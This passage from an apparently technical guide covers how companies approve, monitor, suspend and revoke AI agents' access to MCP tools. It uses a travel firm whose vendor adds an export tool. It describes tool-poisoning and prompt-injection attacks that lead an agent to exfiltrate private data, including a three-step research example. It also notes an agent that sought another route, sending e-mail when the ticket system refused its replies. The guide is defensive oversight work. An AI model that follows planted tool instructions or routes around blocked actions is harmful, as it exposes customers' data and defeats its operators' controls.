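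Enterprise plans can add limits for each role. According to Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans*, new roles start with "Needs approval" for every connector. Roles that existed before Anthropic introduced these permissions start with "Always allow", so that nobody loses access. An administrator can also set a baseline for all connectors, including any the organisation adds later, but it does not explicitly cover tools added later to an existing connector.

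When someone has several roles, the most permissive one applies, so blocking the export for the support team won't stop a member whose other role allows it. Anthropic then compares that role's permission with the organisation-wide policy and applies the stricter of the two, so a tool that nobody should use is best blocked there. These limits also apply in Claude Code, but not to connectors that people run on their own machines.

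"Needs approval" makes Claude ask before each call. It doesn't require anybody to approve a changed tool again.

Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* warns that developers may change the behaviour of a custom connector's tools unexpectedly, and tells users to monitor for this. To change a connector's address or login settings, Anthropic requires the customer to remove the connector and add it again, and every member must then reconnect. Members don't have to reconnect if the vendor keeps the same address, even if it rewrites all the tools.

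Claude for Government, Anthropic's version for public agencies, lets individual members switch on tools that aren't on the administrator's list, and members may give those tools lasting approval. A new tool would not be on the list at first, so an agency that listed one tool in March would by default let its staff decide whether to use an export tool added later.

### Coding tools

Coding tools often connect to servers through a settings file that several people share. HostTracker, a monitoring company, reports that Claude Code prompts for approval the first time it encounters a server in a shared project and saves the answer for that project. A command clears the saved answers so that people can approve the servers again after a change, which suggests that a change may not trigger a new prompt by itself. When Claude Code runs without a person present, it loads these servers without prompting.

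Cursor, by contrast, fixed the flaw in its approvals in July 2025 and now asks again after any edit to a server's entry in the configuration file, which contains the server's command or address. But a remote server can change its tools without anyone editing the file, and that wouldn't trigger a new prompt. Claude Code refreshes a server's tools automatically when the server sends a notice that its list has changed.

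Plugins for coding tools can be easier to keep unchanged after approval. In the community marketplace for Claude Code, Anthropic ties each plugin to one exact state of its source code. Other marketplaces may update plugins automatically. Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*, a consultancy's assessment, reports that this is the default for official marketplaces but not for third-party or local ones. Administrators can change these defaults centrally. A company that wants to read every new version should turn off automatic updates for the official marketplaces too.

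### The answers side by side

"Not stated" means that the documentation cited above gives no clear answer. It doesn't mean that the platform lacks the control.

| Integration | Is the definition frozen? | Who hears of a change? | New tools | Can an administrator require re-approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, published plugin (November and December 2026) | Only until an update passes OpenAI's checks | The developer can see scan results; notice to customers not stated | Off until approved, then the workspace's setting applies | For new tools in many apps; for changed ones, not stated |
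| ChatGPT, custom server (November 2026) | Yes, until an administrator publishes an update | Nobody automatically | Off | Yes, this is the default |
| Claude, directory connector (July and December 2026) | No | Not stated | Available at the next connection; organisation setting not stated | Not stated, though administrators can block tools |
| Claude, custom connector (December 2026) | Not stated | Customers have to monitor changes | Not stated | Not stated, though administrators can block tools |
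| Claude for Government (2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Each member decides | Not stated |
| Claude Code, server in a shared project (2026) | No, the tool list can refresh | Not stated | Not stated | Users can clear earlier answers |
| Cursor, server in a settings file (since July 2025) | The entry, but not a remote server's tools | The user, when the entry changes | Not stated | Automatic for edits to the entry |

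A company can fill some of these gaps with its own test server. The administrator connects the server with one harmless tool and approves it, then rewords the tool's description, adds one tool that reads and one that writes, and finally removes the original. After each step, the administrator records which tools the agent can call, which description the agent receives and whether anyone got a notice. The test takes an afternoon and works on any host that accepts custom servers, including products from Microsoft, Google or GitHub, whose rules may differ from those described here. It doesn't cover integrations from a platform's own directory, which may follow other rules, as they do in ChatGPT.

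### What remains for the customer

The vendor's export tool would have a fair chance of passing a platform's review. Anthropic asks for narrow, accurate descriptions, separate tools for reading and writing, and correct hints. `export_customers` meets all three criteria. Anthropic also rejects descriptions that push Claude towards outside software the user didn't request, but the new sentence in `lookup_customer` points to another tool on the same server. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the vendor had built a useful feature and described it honestly.

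The travel company would still have good reason to refuse it, because of the agent's other tools and the narrow purpose of the grant. A platform that reviews the tool for all its customers doesn't take either into account. It also can't know that booking questions have stopped coming in or that the head of customer support has left, so the company has to do its own reviews, however good the platform's checks are.

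Platforms offer protection that a customer can't easily arrange alone. If OpenAI finds that an app is malicious, it can disable the app for everybody and notify the affected administrators. It also lets Enterprise administrators restrict what the model may put into a tool's inputs, for example by allowing e-mail only to approved domains. A domain restriction wouldn't suit the travel company, whose customers could have addresses anywhere, but the company could require a six-character booking reference in every lookup. That requirement would hold even if the vendor reworded the tool's description, though it wouldn't limit the export, which takes no booking reference.

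For the customer database, the administrator would turn off new actions where the platform allows it, keep the daily comparison running and take each alert to the grant's owner. The register should also record which platform rule the approval relied on and when somebody last checked that rule. A company that approved a ChatGPT app under the old lock, expecting OpenAI's reviewers to read every later change to the app's tools, now has an approval based on a rule that no longer exists.

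## Deciding which changes suspend or end access

The vendor's update on day 47 arrives on a Saturday, when the administrator is away. The comparison shows a new export tool and a new description for the lookup, but the person on duty doesn't know whether stopping the lookups would be sensible or a serious mistake. If the company has already decided how to treat such an alert, the host can act at once and somebody with authority can deal with the rest on Monday.

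A trigger rule sets this out. It names an event, the signal that reveals it, the action that the host takes automatically, the person who decides next, and the time limit after which access ends. For a server that moves, the rule might be:

If the host name in the server's address changes without notice, the host stops all calls to the server. The administrator phones the vendor to ask about the move. If nobody has confirmed it within five working days, the company revokes the grant.

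Without the last sentence, a suspended grant could linger for years with a working token and nobody responsible for it.

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend rules of this kind, which they call trigger-action protocols, to restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. Their guidance doesn't specify which events should lead to which restrictions, but it advises against letting agents change their own privileges. The host should therefore carry out the rules, and the agent shouldn't be able to lift a suspension.

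NIST has no finished guide on which changes should suspend or end an agent's access, so for now a company has to write its own list of triggers. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public in February how organisations should revoke agents' keys and whether permissions can change automatically when an agent's circumstances do. NIST published ten principles in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and NIST acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet them yet. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments in November.

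### Would the approver have needed to know?

One way to decide whether a change is material is to ask whether the approver would have needed to know about it, even if they would still have approved access. For example, if another firm buys the database vendor, the administrator might well have approved the new owner too, but only after checking it. That check hasn't happened, so the sale is material.

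If the approver has left or can't remember, somebody can judge most changes from the register by writing the new fact into the record and checking whether it contradicts the purpose, expected use or worst misuse that the owner described. A change that only removes something usually passes. An exception could be the vendor withdrawing `lookup_customer`, because the agent might then look for another way to find bookings, just as it sent answers by e-mail when the ticket system refused its replies.

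### Four responses

| Response | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | Access continues, and the next reviewer sees the change | Nobody may look at it for months |
| Hold | The agent keeps the approved tools, definitions and scopes, and the host blocks anything new | The code behind an approved tool may have changed |
| Suspend | The host blocks every call under the grant but keeps the credential | Work stops |
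| Revoke | The company ends the grant and cancels its credentials | Getting access back requires a new approval |

A hold delays the new version of a tool while the agent keeps working. It works well for a package locked to one version on the company's own machine, because the old definition and the old code stay together.

With a remote server, the company can hold only the tool's definition, so the held description can become false when the vendor changes how the tool works. Suppose the vendor changes `lookup_customer` to accept part of a booking reference and return every match, and updates the description accordingly. If the host keeps the old description, the model still reads that the tool finds one customer, but a call with an incomplete reference now returns several.

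A change in the definition is also a sign that the vendor has released an update, which may contain new code. Keeping the old text protects the model from new wording, such as a sentence that recommends the export tool, but it doesn't show that the approved tool still works as before. If the company can't lock the code, it needs another reason to trust it, such as advance notice from the vendor and test calls that give the usual answers. Otherwise it should suspend the tool when the data is sensitive.

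### The travel company's triggers

The company could use the following rules for all its integrations. The numbers are choices that suit the customer database, and the limits in the last column apply if nobody decides.

| Event | Signal | Automatic action | Who decides next | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tool on an approved server | Daily comparison | Hold: block the new tool | Owner | None; the tool stays off |
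| Changed description | Daily comparison | Hold; suspend if the new text names another tool and the vendor gave no notice | Administrator | Access ends after 5 working days |
| Wider scope | Request for new consent, or alert from the provider | Hold: keep the old token | Owner | The request lapses after 10 working days |
| New address or operator, without notice | Different host name or company name | Suspend | Administrator, after phoning the vendor | Access ends after 5 working days |
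| Published vulnerability | Vendor's notices and public databases of flaws | Log; suspend if attackers are using the flaw | Administrator | Access ends after 10 working days without a fix |
| Abandoned project | No release or reply for six months | Log | Owner | Access ends after 90 days |
| Another tool for the same agent | Host's settings differ from the register | Hold: block the newcomer | Owners of the agent's other grants | None; the newcomer stays off |
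| More sensitive data | Answers contain a field that isn't in the register | Suspend | Owner | Access ends after 5 working days |
| New model or more autonomy | Platform's notice or a colleague's request | Hold: keep the old model and any human checks | Operations director | The request lapses after 10 working days |
| Owner leaves | Personnel department's list of leavers | Log; the deputy takes temporary custody | Deputy | Access ends after 14 days |
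| Purpose ends | Owner's notice or end of the project | Revoke | Nobody; a new use needs a new case | Same day |
| Long disuse | No calls for 10 working days | Suspend | Owner | Access ends after another 10 working days |
| Lookups that match no open ticket | Five in an hour | Suspend | Administrator and owner | Access ends after 2 working days |
| Data sent to an unexpected destination | E-mail log or a message to an invented customer | Suspend all the agent's grants | Operations director | Access ends after 2 working days |
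| Daily comparison fails | "Could not check" alert | Log; suspend after three days | Administrator | Access ends after 5 working days |

When a vulnerability is published, the old version of the tool is the dangerous one, so the usual reason for holding back a new release doesn't apply. If a fix exists, the administrator should read what else the new release changes and install it quickly. If attackers are already using the flaw and there is no fix, agents have to stop using the tool. If a project has been abandoned, the owner has 90 days to find a replacement, even if the project has no known flaws, because nobody will fix the next one.

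When a server's address changes, the host has to suspend access before its next call, because each call carries the company's token. If the host kept making calls while the administrator decided, it could send the token to a stranger. Most such moves are probably routine, as Kraishan found in the registry, and a vendor that gives notice can avoid the interruption.

A new model can change the risk even if every tool stays the same. It may follow instructions in a tool's output more readily, or combine tools in ways that its predecessor didn't. ASD's ACSC recommends evaluating agents under different models, tools and levels of autonomy. If a platform replaces the old model and offers no way to keep it, the company should rerun its own tests that day and suspend the sensitive grants if the agent fails them.

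The ten-day limit on disuse suits the database, which the agent should be using every working day. Tools for less frequent tasks need a longer limit.

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks, offers one way to check these rules for gaps. Its list for agents includes misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of privileges and compromised suppliers. Its list for MCP, which was still in beta in November 2026, adds expanding scopes, poisoned tools, unapproved servers and missing logs. Missing logs are easy to overlook because most triggers depend on somebody receiving a signal. The last row of the table covers cases where that signal fails. Unapproved servers aren't in the table because the company already blocks unregistered connections.

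#### When the agent behaves differently

Commentators disagree about how strongly to respond when an agent behaves unexpectedly. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) recommends an investigation when an agent starts acting outside its intended scope. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* recommends reducing or revoking the agent's privileges. Suspending access gives the investigator time without leaving the tools open to the agent, and the company can restore access within minutes if the explanation is innocent.

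The choice of signal matters more. A limit on the number of lookups would slow an attacker, but it would also stop the agent when customers need it most. The owner expects at most 400 lookups a day, or about 50 an hour, so the company could suspend the agent's access to the database at 150 an hour. At that rate, somebody guessing booking references would need about three days to find one customer, using the earlier figure of one success in 11,000. But when a storm cancels flights, thousands of real customers write at once, and their lookups would exceed the limit.

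Lookups that match no open ticket are a better signal than a busy hour. During a storm, the references still come from customers' messages, so even a mistyped reference appears in the ticket. A busy hour should therefore only trigger an alert, while five unmatched lookups should suspend the grant.

Anyone who can influence the agent may also be able to set off a trigger deliberately. A prankster could write to customer support with instructions that make the agent look up invented references, and the host would then suspend its access to the database. Suspending access is still better than letting the lookups continue, but the company should plan for it. ASD's ACSC recommends designs that keep working in part when some functions fail. Without the database, the agent could still answer questions about policies and pass booking questions to staff. The host should tell the model to do this,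 so that it doesn't try to get the data another way.

### Two tools that are harmless apart

Suppose the company had connected the customer database in March and the e-mail sender in April. The person reviewing the database would see a tool that reads private data, attached to an agent that can write only to customers who have opened tickets, and could reasonably approve it. The person reviewing the e-mail sender would see a tool that sends confirmations and reads nothing, and could reasonably approve it too.

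Together, the tools let the agent look up any customer whose reference it has and send the details to any address. An attacker only needs to give the agent instructions, which they can do through the ticket system.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of attack in three steps. The agent uses one tool to read an outsider's text containing hidden instructions, a second to collect private data, and a third to send the data out. In the paper's example, a user asks about recent posts on a social network. One post contains instructions for the agent to read a settings file with access keys in it and e-mail the file to the attacker. The attacker doesn't have to break into any of the servers, and the user sees an ordinary answer.

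The researchers examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and classed 8.7% of the tools and 27.2% of the servers as exploitable in such attacks. These figures show how common exploitable tools and servers are, but they don't count actual thefts.

Approval should apply to the agent's whole set of tools. For example, an agent may be approved to use the database alongside the ticket system and the document search. If somebody then adds an e-mail sender, the agent has a set of tools that nobody has approved. If each integration were approved separately, the database's record would still show the same server, tool and scope after this change, although the approval would now cover a risk that nobody had considered.

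Instead of studying every combination of tools, an administrator can record whether each tool brings in outsiders' text, reads private data or sends data out. Ten tools require 30 short answers, whereas they form 120 possible groups of three. The administrator then checks whether a new tool adds one of these abilities or widens one that the agent already has. The ticket system can already send replies, but only to the customer who opened the ticket. In April, the e-mail sender widens this to anyone, which a simple "yes" under sending would not show.

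Until the owners decide, the host blocks only the new tool, and the agent's existing work continues. The owners can also approve the pair with a restriction. If the e-mail sender accepts only the address on the booking, a manipulated agent could send people unwanted confirmations of their own trips, but it couldn't e-mail the details to a stranger. It could still put those details in a ticket reply to an attacker, so the check on who is asking remains necessary.

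How to judge such combinations is also unsettled in official guidance. Booth and colleagues asked how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has gathered from several tools, and whether a user who is allowed to see each piece is also allowed to see the combined answer.

### Strict and lenient rules

While somebody investigates an alert, the company pays either for the interruption or for the risk of continuing. Let c be the cost of a day without the tool, L the loss from a day of continued access if the change is harmful, and p the chance that it is. If the decision takes D days, suspending costs cD, and continuing costs pLD on average. Suspending is therefore cheaper when

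p > c/L

Suppose staff would need three minutes to make each of 300 lookups a day by hand. That is 15 hours of work, or £300 at £20 an hour. If a harmful change would cost £60,000 a day, the company should suspend the agent's access to the database whenever it thinks the chance of harm is greater than 1 in 200, which is £300 divided by £60,000. A guess of 1 in 50 for an unannounced move to a new address would justify a suspension, but 1 in 5,000 for a reworded sentence wouldn't. These figures are invented. With real ones, an administrator may find it easier to judge whether a risk is above or below the threshold than to estimate it exactly.

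A longer investigation increases the loss from both choices in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is better. This assumes that the loss builds up evenly over time. A thief may take everything in the first hour, in which case a suspension helps only if it is automatic.

The calculation also leaves out how repeated alarms affect the people who answer them. The larger organisation in the earlier example has 40 integrations and 240 changes a year, of which 24 are material. If it suspended access for half a day after every change, it would lose 120 integration-days of service a year, 108 of them over trivial changes. Owners would soon learn that "restore" is almost always the right answer. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that agents that ask too often condition people to click "allow" to keep work moving. It compares this with attacks that flood someone with login prompts until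 they accept one.

Strict rules can therefore stop fewer harmful changes than selective ones. Suppose that people who handle 240 suspensions a year recognise 60% of the 24 material changes, or about 14. More selective rules might suspend access only 60 times and include 20 of the material changes. If people then have time to read properly and recognise 90% of those, they catch 18. Nobody has measured these rates for suspended tools, though the decline in refusals during Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests a similar effect.

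### Small changes that add up

Lenient rules have the opposite weakness, because a tool can change a great deal through steps that each look trivial. Suppose the vendor rewords the lookup four times in twelve weeks:

| Week | Description of `lookup_customer` |
|---|---|
| 0 | Finds one customer by booking reference |
| 3 | Finds one customer by booking reference or e-mail address |
| 6 | Finds one customer by booking reference, e-mail address or surname |
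| 9 | Finds customers by booking reference, e-mail address or any part of a surname |
| 12 | Finds customers by booking reference, e-mail address or any part of a surname. Returns at most 50 matches |

Between week 0 and week 12, the tool went from finding one customer by a hard-to-guess code to listing 50 people whose names contain "sm", a change the approver would certainly have needed to know about. An administrator who compares week 12 only with week 9 would miss this and see a new limit, which looks like an improvement.

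The remedy is to compare each new version with both the last accepted version and the original baseline. The first comparison shows the latest change, and the second shows how much the tool has changed since someone considered it as a whole. If the administrator accepts a small edit, the host can use the new text, but it should keep the original as the baseline until someone makes a new written case for the whole grant. Replacing the baseline after each small edit would erase the evidence of earlier edits.

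The same method works for scopes, data and neighbouring tools. OWASP describes scope creep as temporary or loosely defined permissions that expand over time. A comparison with last week's permissions could easily miss that expansion. The program should show the accumulated differences only when something new has changed, so that it doesn't repeat the same long list every morning. The administrator then asks the question about the approver twice, once for the latest change and once for all the accumulated changes.

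### The decision on day 47

On Saturday 18 April, the host blocks `export_customers` because it is a new tool. The host also suspends `lookup_customer` because its new description names another tool and the vendor gave no notice. The agent passes booking questions to the weekend staff, who use the vendor's website. If nobody decides by the end of Friday 24 April, the grant will end.

The suspension protects what the agent can reach outside the customer database. A hostile server could put instructions in its answers that lead the agent to e-mail customers' tickets to a stranger. Keeping the old description wouldn't prevent this, because those instructions would come from the server's code. The suspension can't protect the database itself from an intruder at the vendor, who could copy it without the agent's help.

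On Monday, the administrator phones the vendor, using the number in the contract. The vendor confirms that it published the update, that another client had asked for the export, and that the lookup's code hasn't changed. The administrator looks up several invented customers and gets the usual answers. The call and the test don't prove that the code is the same, but an intruder is now an unlikely explanation. If the vendor had known nothing about the update, the company would have revoked the token immediately.

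The head of customer support then considers the export. Marketing might find it useful, but the agent answers one customer at a time and has no task that needs the whole database. The decision goes into the register:

> 20 April 2026: We refuse `export_customers`. We approved this grant for one lookup at a time, and the agent can send e-mail to anyone, so a single manipulated call could expose every customer's data. `lookup_customer` may resume with the description we approved on 2 March. The token's scope still permits exports, so only our host blocks them. We have asked the vendor for a scope that excludes exports and will raise this again before the grant expires on 31 May.

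If the host can't keep the old description, the company can accept the new one while the export stays blocked. The extra sentence would then recommend a tool the agent doesn't have, which might cause an occasional failed call. The administrator should still ask the vendor to remove the sentence, because it would matter again if somebody enabled the export later.

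## Revoking access, checking that it is gone, and restoring it

Suppose the vendor had told the administrator on Monday 20 April that nobody there had published an update. An intruder would then be the most likely explanation, and the company would revoke the grant. The administrator removes the customer database from the host's settings and asks the agent about a booking. The agent replies that it can't look bookings up, so its access seems to be gone.

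But the administrator has only removed the host's entry for the server. The vendor still accepts the token, and the host sent it to the server with every call, including any calls after the intruder arrived. It is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, so an intruder with a copy could read customers' records without going through the travel company's agent.

### Where access can remain

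| Place | What can survive | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool in the host | The same integration in another host, such as a colleague's coding tool | Blocking it in every host |
| Consent at the provider | The host's permission to get new tokens | Removing the host from the provider's list of authorised apps |
| Refresh token | A way to get new access tokens without a login | Revoking it at the provider |
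| Access token | Calls until the token expires | Revoking it if the provider can, otherwise waiting |
| Static API key | Calls for as long as the key exists | Deleting the key at the provider |
| Cached decision | An old "allow" in a server or gateway | Clearing the cache or restarting the program |
| Open session | Work that the server has already accepted | Ending the session and cancelling its jobs |
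| Sub-agents | Copies of the token, or credentials derived from it | Revoking the credentials and stopping the sub-agents |
| Data | Customers' details in the agent's memory, in tickets or with the vendor | Deleting them, as far as anyone can |

The administrator should block the tool in the host first, because this takes seconds. But they should keep the host's entry for now, because the host may need the stored token to revoke it.

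### Ending an OAuth grant

When the administrator logged in on 2 March, the vendor recorded the consent and issued an access token. It probably also issued a longer-lasting refresh token, which the host exchanges for a new access token whenever the old one expires.

The standard way to cancel these tokens is RFC 7009, which Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, set out. The host sends the token to a special address at the vendor's authorization server, the program that issues tokens. With invented values, the request looks like this:

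```http
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: login.vendor.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

token=8xLOxBtZp8&token_type_hint=refresh_token&client_id=travel-host
```

The server then invalidates the token. If it is a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, provided that it can revoke access tokens. The final draft of the standard, edited by Lodderstedt, notes that the revocation may reach some of a provider's servers later than others. A success code is weak evidence that access has been revoked, because under the standard the server sends the same code for a token it doesn't recognise. An administrator who submitted an outdated refresh token by mistake would see no error.

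How a provider revokes an access token depends on how its servers check tokens. *Revoking Access*, a guide for OAuth developers, describes two designs. If the server looks up each token in a database, a revoked token fails at the next request. A self-encoded token carries its own scopes, expiry time and signature, so a server can accept it without consulting any other system. The provider then has to either block refreshes and wait for the token to expire, or send its servers a list of revoked tokens to check.

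Short token lifetimes limit that wait. Kanidm, an open-source login system, proposes access tokens that last 15 minutes and checks at each refresh whether somebody has revoked the session. Redpanda's *rpk ai oauth-client revoke-tokens* describes a command that cancels every refresh token its AI gateway has issued to a client. It warns that access tokens may keep working until they expire, "typically minutes".

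The order of the steps can matter. Tableau's *Revoke Access Token* tells users of its MCP server to reset the consent before they revoke the token, because the reset request needs a valid token. Similarly, if the travel company deleted the host's entry first, it might erase the only stored copy of the refresh token. The host then couldn't send the token to the vendor for revocation, and the administrator would have to find the connection in the vendor's list of authorised apps.

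Users may also be able to reconnect after their tokens are cancelled. Notion's *Revoke an MCP client connection* describes a command that ends one member's tokens for one client, but the member can connect the client again if the workspace's policy allows it. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* describes two options. An administrator can revoke one user's connection, which the user can re-create, or revoke the client, which ends every connection made through it. At the travel company, a helpful colleague who saw "please reconnect" on Tuesday could undo Monday's revocation with one login, so the host has to keep blocking the server.

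### What MCP requires

According to the NSA's May 2026 guidance, which cites the November 2025 version of MCP, the protocol doesn't specify how to manage a token's lifecycle, including refresh, revocation and reuse. The NSA adds that some drafts recommend expiry and rotation, but the core specification doesn't require such management.

The July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol (MCP) only partly changes this. Authorization is still optional, but a server that uses it must reject expired and invalid tokens. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens. For public clients, which are programs such as desktop apps that can't keep a secret, it also requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token as the client uses it. This makes a stolen refresh token less useful, but it doesn't give a customer any way to end access. RFC 7009 isn't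 among the standards that MCP lists, so a vendor can comply fully with MCP without offering revocation.

The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation project that hosts MCP, notes that MCP's July version documents how clients can request refresh tokens for long-running agents. So developers have clearer instructions for keeping an agent's access than for ending it.

An optional extension goes further by bringing in the company's identity provider, the system through which employees log in. The extension became stable on 18 June, after the NSA's guidance, according to MCP Directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)*. The host asks the identity provider for a signed statement about the user, then exchanges it for an access token from the vendor. To revoke access, an administrator changes the policy at the identity provider. According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed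 Authorization*, this takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients".

That promise is too strong. The draft standard behind the extension, IETF's *ID JWT Authz Grant* (2026), advises vendors not to issue refresh tokens, so the host has to return to the identity provider for a new statement. But in the draft's examples, the statement lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours. A host that obtained a statement just before the policy changed could exchange it up to five minutes later and keep its access for another day. Vendors choose their own lifetimes, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth*, which describes a beta version for Claude, gives one hour as an example of a short lifetime.

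The extension still fixes a problem with ordinary OAuth connections. Ngiam, writing for the vendor MintMCP, explains that the identity provider often isn't involved in granting them access, so disabling an employee's login may leave the employee's connections working. With the extension, one change stops renewals everywhere. But it was designed for employees, so the travel company would have to find out how it handles a support agent that runs with nobody logged in.

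### Buildkite and OpenAI

Buildkite, a service that builds and tests software, gives administrators a button for suspected security incidents. As Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* explains, it cancels the organisation's existing OAuth access and refresh tokens, including those for its remote MCP server. The revocation runs in the background, so it may not be complete when the administrator closes the page. It also leaves several kinds of access untouched:

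- personal API tokens
- agent tokens, which belong to Buildkite's build machines and have nothing to do with AI agents
- browser sessions
- OAuth tokens that came without a refresh token
- access to other organisations
- any authorization that somebody makes after the administrator confirms

The fourth item is the easiest to miss, because those are OAuth tokens and the button is labeled "Revoke OAuth access". An AI agent that connects with a personal API token would also keep working. To remove that access, an administrator has to use a different page, described in Buildkite's *Managing API access tokens*. Another setting restricts who can create API tokens, but Buildkite states that existing tokens keep working.

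OpenAI's settings for ChatGPT have a similar limit. According to OpenAI, when an administrator changes the policy for an app's future actions, the consent that users or administrators gave at the provider stays in place. If the travel company set the database app to "Disable new actions", thinking this revoked access, the vendor would still list ChatGPT as an authorised app. OpenAI also lets a company restrict which workspaces can connect accounts from its e-mail domain, but this doesn't affect existing connections either.

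ChatGPT can request permissions for several Microsoft apps at once, which complicates revoking access to just one. If a company stops using Outlook through ChatGPT, Teams may still need one of the same permissions. Removing that permission in Entra would break Teams, but leaving it would keep part of the access the company meant to end. If the permission stays, the record should name it and the app that needs it.

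Both companies document these limits openly, and a button that cancelled everything would also interrupt unaffected work. GitHub's emergency controls used to act on all of a user's credentials together. Since August 2026, administrators can cancel one type of credential and leave the others working, as GitHub announced in *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026). To do this, the administrator has to know which type the agent used, which is a good reason to record it in the register.

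### Keys, caches, sessions and sub-agents

Revoking OAuth access does not affect a static API key, which involves no consent screen or refresh. Local MCP servers usually read such keys from the settings of the machine they run on, and deleting the server leaves the key valid. Revocation rules can differ even between one provider's keys. GitHub's *Reviewing and revoking personal access tokens in your organization* explains that owners can revoke the newer, fine-grained tokens but not the older "classic" ones, which work until they expire unless the organisation has restricted them. To cut off one of several programs that share a key, the company normally creates a new key, moves the other programs to it and deletes the old one. If the key has been stolen, the company should delete it first, even though this interrupts the other programs.

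ASD's ACSC recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete, which leaves less to revoke. To address cached decisions, the agencies recommend a central policy service that checks the agent's identity and permissions on every request. ASD's ACSC also recommends that such systems fail safely, so the agent stops if the policy service breaks down. The central check covers only calls that pass through it, so a thief who has the vendor's token can still call the vendor directly.

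A server that checks the token only when a session opens may keep answering after the revocation. It may also finish a job it accepted earlier, such as a large export. The administrator should ask the vendor to end open sessions and cancel running jobs. Sessions are less of a problem in the July version of MCP, which requires the client to send its authorization with every request. But hosts and servers on older versions still have sessions, and the Agentic AI Foundation explains that servers can now use explicit state handles, which are identifiers that let a client continue earlier work.

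An agent may delegate part of its task to sub-agents, sometimes without the operator's knowledge. If the sub-agents hold copies of the agent's token, revoking the token at the vendor stops them all, but blocking the main agent in the host might not. If a sub-agent has exchanged the token for its own credential, somebody has to know that credential exists in order to revoke it. ASD's ACSC therefore recommends that every delegation have an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants.

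### Passing the revocation on

Because an agent's access may be spread across many systems, standards bodies have worked on ways for one system to notify the others. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how a sender delivers signed notices of security events to a subscribed receiver. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines specific notices, such as those for a revoked session or a changed credential. If the travel company's identity provider sent the database vendor a notice of a revoked session, the vendor could cancel its tokens before they expired.

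The receiver decides how to react, and a vendor that hasn't subscribed isn't notified. MCP doesn't list either standard, so a customer has to ask each vendor about them.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a more direct method, in which an identity provider or incident tool would send an authorization server a command to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login before issuing more. The proposal is still a draft. Because the command applies to a user, and the travel company's administrator personally authorised the database connection, it could also cancel everything else the administrator had connected at the same vendor.

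### Data that stays behind

Revoking an agent's access stops it from reading more data, but doesn't erase what it has already read. Booking details may still be in the agent's saved memory, in ticket notes and in both companies' logs. According to OpenAI, information in chats follows the workspace's retention rules, and information sent to a connected service falls under that service's terms.

The company should clear the agent's memory of customer details and ask the vendor to confirm in writing what it has deleted. The company should keep the logs until the investigation is over. Memory can also make a test misleading, because an agent asked about a booking it handled last week may answer correctly without any access to the database.

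### Twenty-nine hours

How long could a malicious update leave the company exposed? Suppose the daily scan has just finished when the update arrives, so that up to 24 hours pass before the next one. The administrator and the owner then take 4 hours to decide. The vendor blocks refreshes at once but can't cancel the current access token, which lasts up to another hour:

24 + 4 + 1 = 29 hours

That is the worst case on a working day. The average is 12 + 4 + 0.5 = 16.5 hours if the update is equally likely to come at any time between scans, and the revocation at any time in a token's lifetime.

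The scan is by far the easiest step to shorten. Scanning every hour instead of once a day saves 23 hours. It takes only 23 more requests a day and hardly increases the number of alerts, because the vendor makes no more changes than before. Deciding in 2 hours would save 2 hours, but somebody would have to be on call. Tokens that last 15 minutes would save 45 minutes, if the vendor agreed to issue them.

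Automatic suspension saves the 4 hours of deciding, but only for calls through the host:

| Arrangement | The agent loses access within | A stolen token stops working within |
|---|---|---|
| Daily scan, people decide | 28 hours | 29 hours |
| Daily scan, automatic suspension | 24 hours | 29 hours |
| Hourly scan, people decide | 5 hours | 6 hours |
| Hourly scan, automatic suspension | 1 hour | 6 hours |
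| Hourly scan, automatic revocation | 1 hour | 2 hours |

Suspension doesn't help with a stolen token because the token stays valid at the vendor. For the most serious triggers, the company could have the host revoke the token immediately and accept that a false alarm will require a new login. If the host also checks the tool definitions for changes each time it fetches them, it can block a changed tool before the new definition reaches the model.

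A decision within four hours is optimistic for a weekend. If the alert came at nine on Saturday morning and nobody decided until one o'clock on Monday afternoon, the decision would take 52 hours and the total would be 77. Automatic suspension would then cut off the agent's side of the connection 52 hours sooner. If the vendor issued 24-hour access tokens, as in the IETF draft, even the working-day total would be 52 hours, with the token's lifetime adding as much delay as the daily scan.

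All these figures assume that the scan can detect the change. If the vendor changed the tool's code but not its definition, timing would start much later.

### Checking that access is gone

The best evidence that access is gone is a call that used to work and now fails. Before the revocation, the administrator saves the current tokens somewhere secure and uses the access token to look up an invented customer. After the revocation, the administrator repeats the call. It has to go straight to the vendor's server, because once the host blocks the tool, a call through the host would fail even if the token still worked.

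| Reply | What it means |
|---|---|
| The customer's record | The token still works |
| Error 403 | The server accepts the token but not for this request, so other calls may succeed |
| Error 401 | The server rejects the token |
| No reply, or another error | Nothing either way |

If the vendor can't cancel access tokens, the administrator has to repeat the test after the last access token should have expired. A 401 error at that point could just mean that the token expired, so the administrator also tries to exchange the latest refresh token for a new access token, and that attempt must fail too. Afterwards the administrator deletes the saved copies of the tokens.

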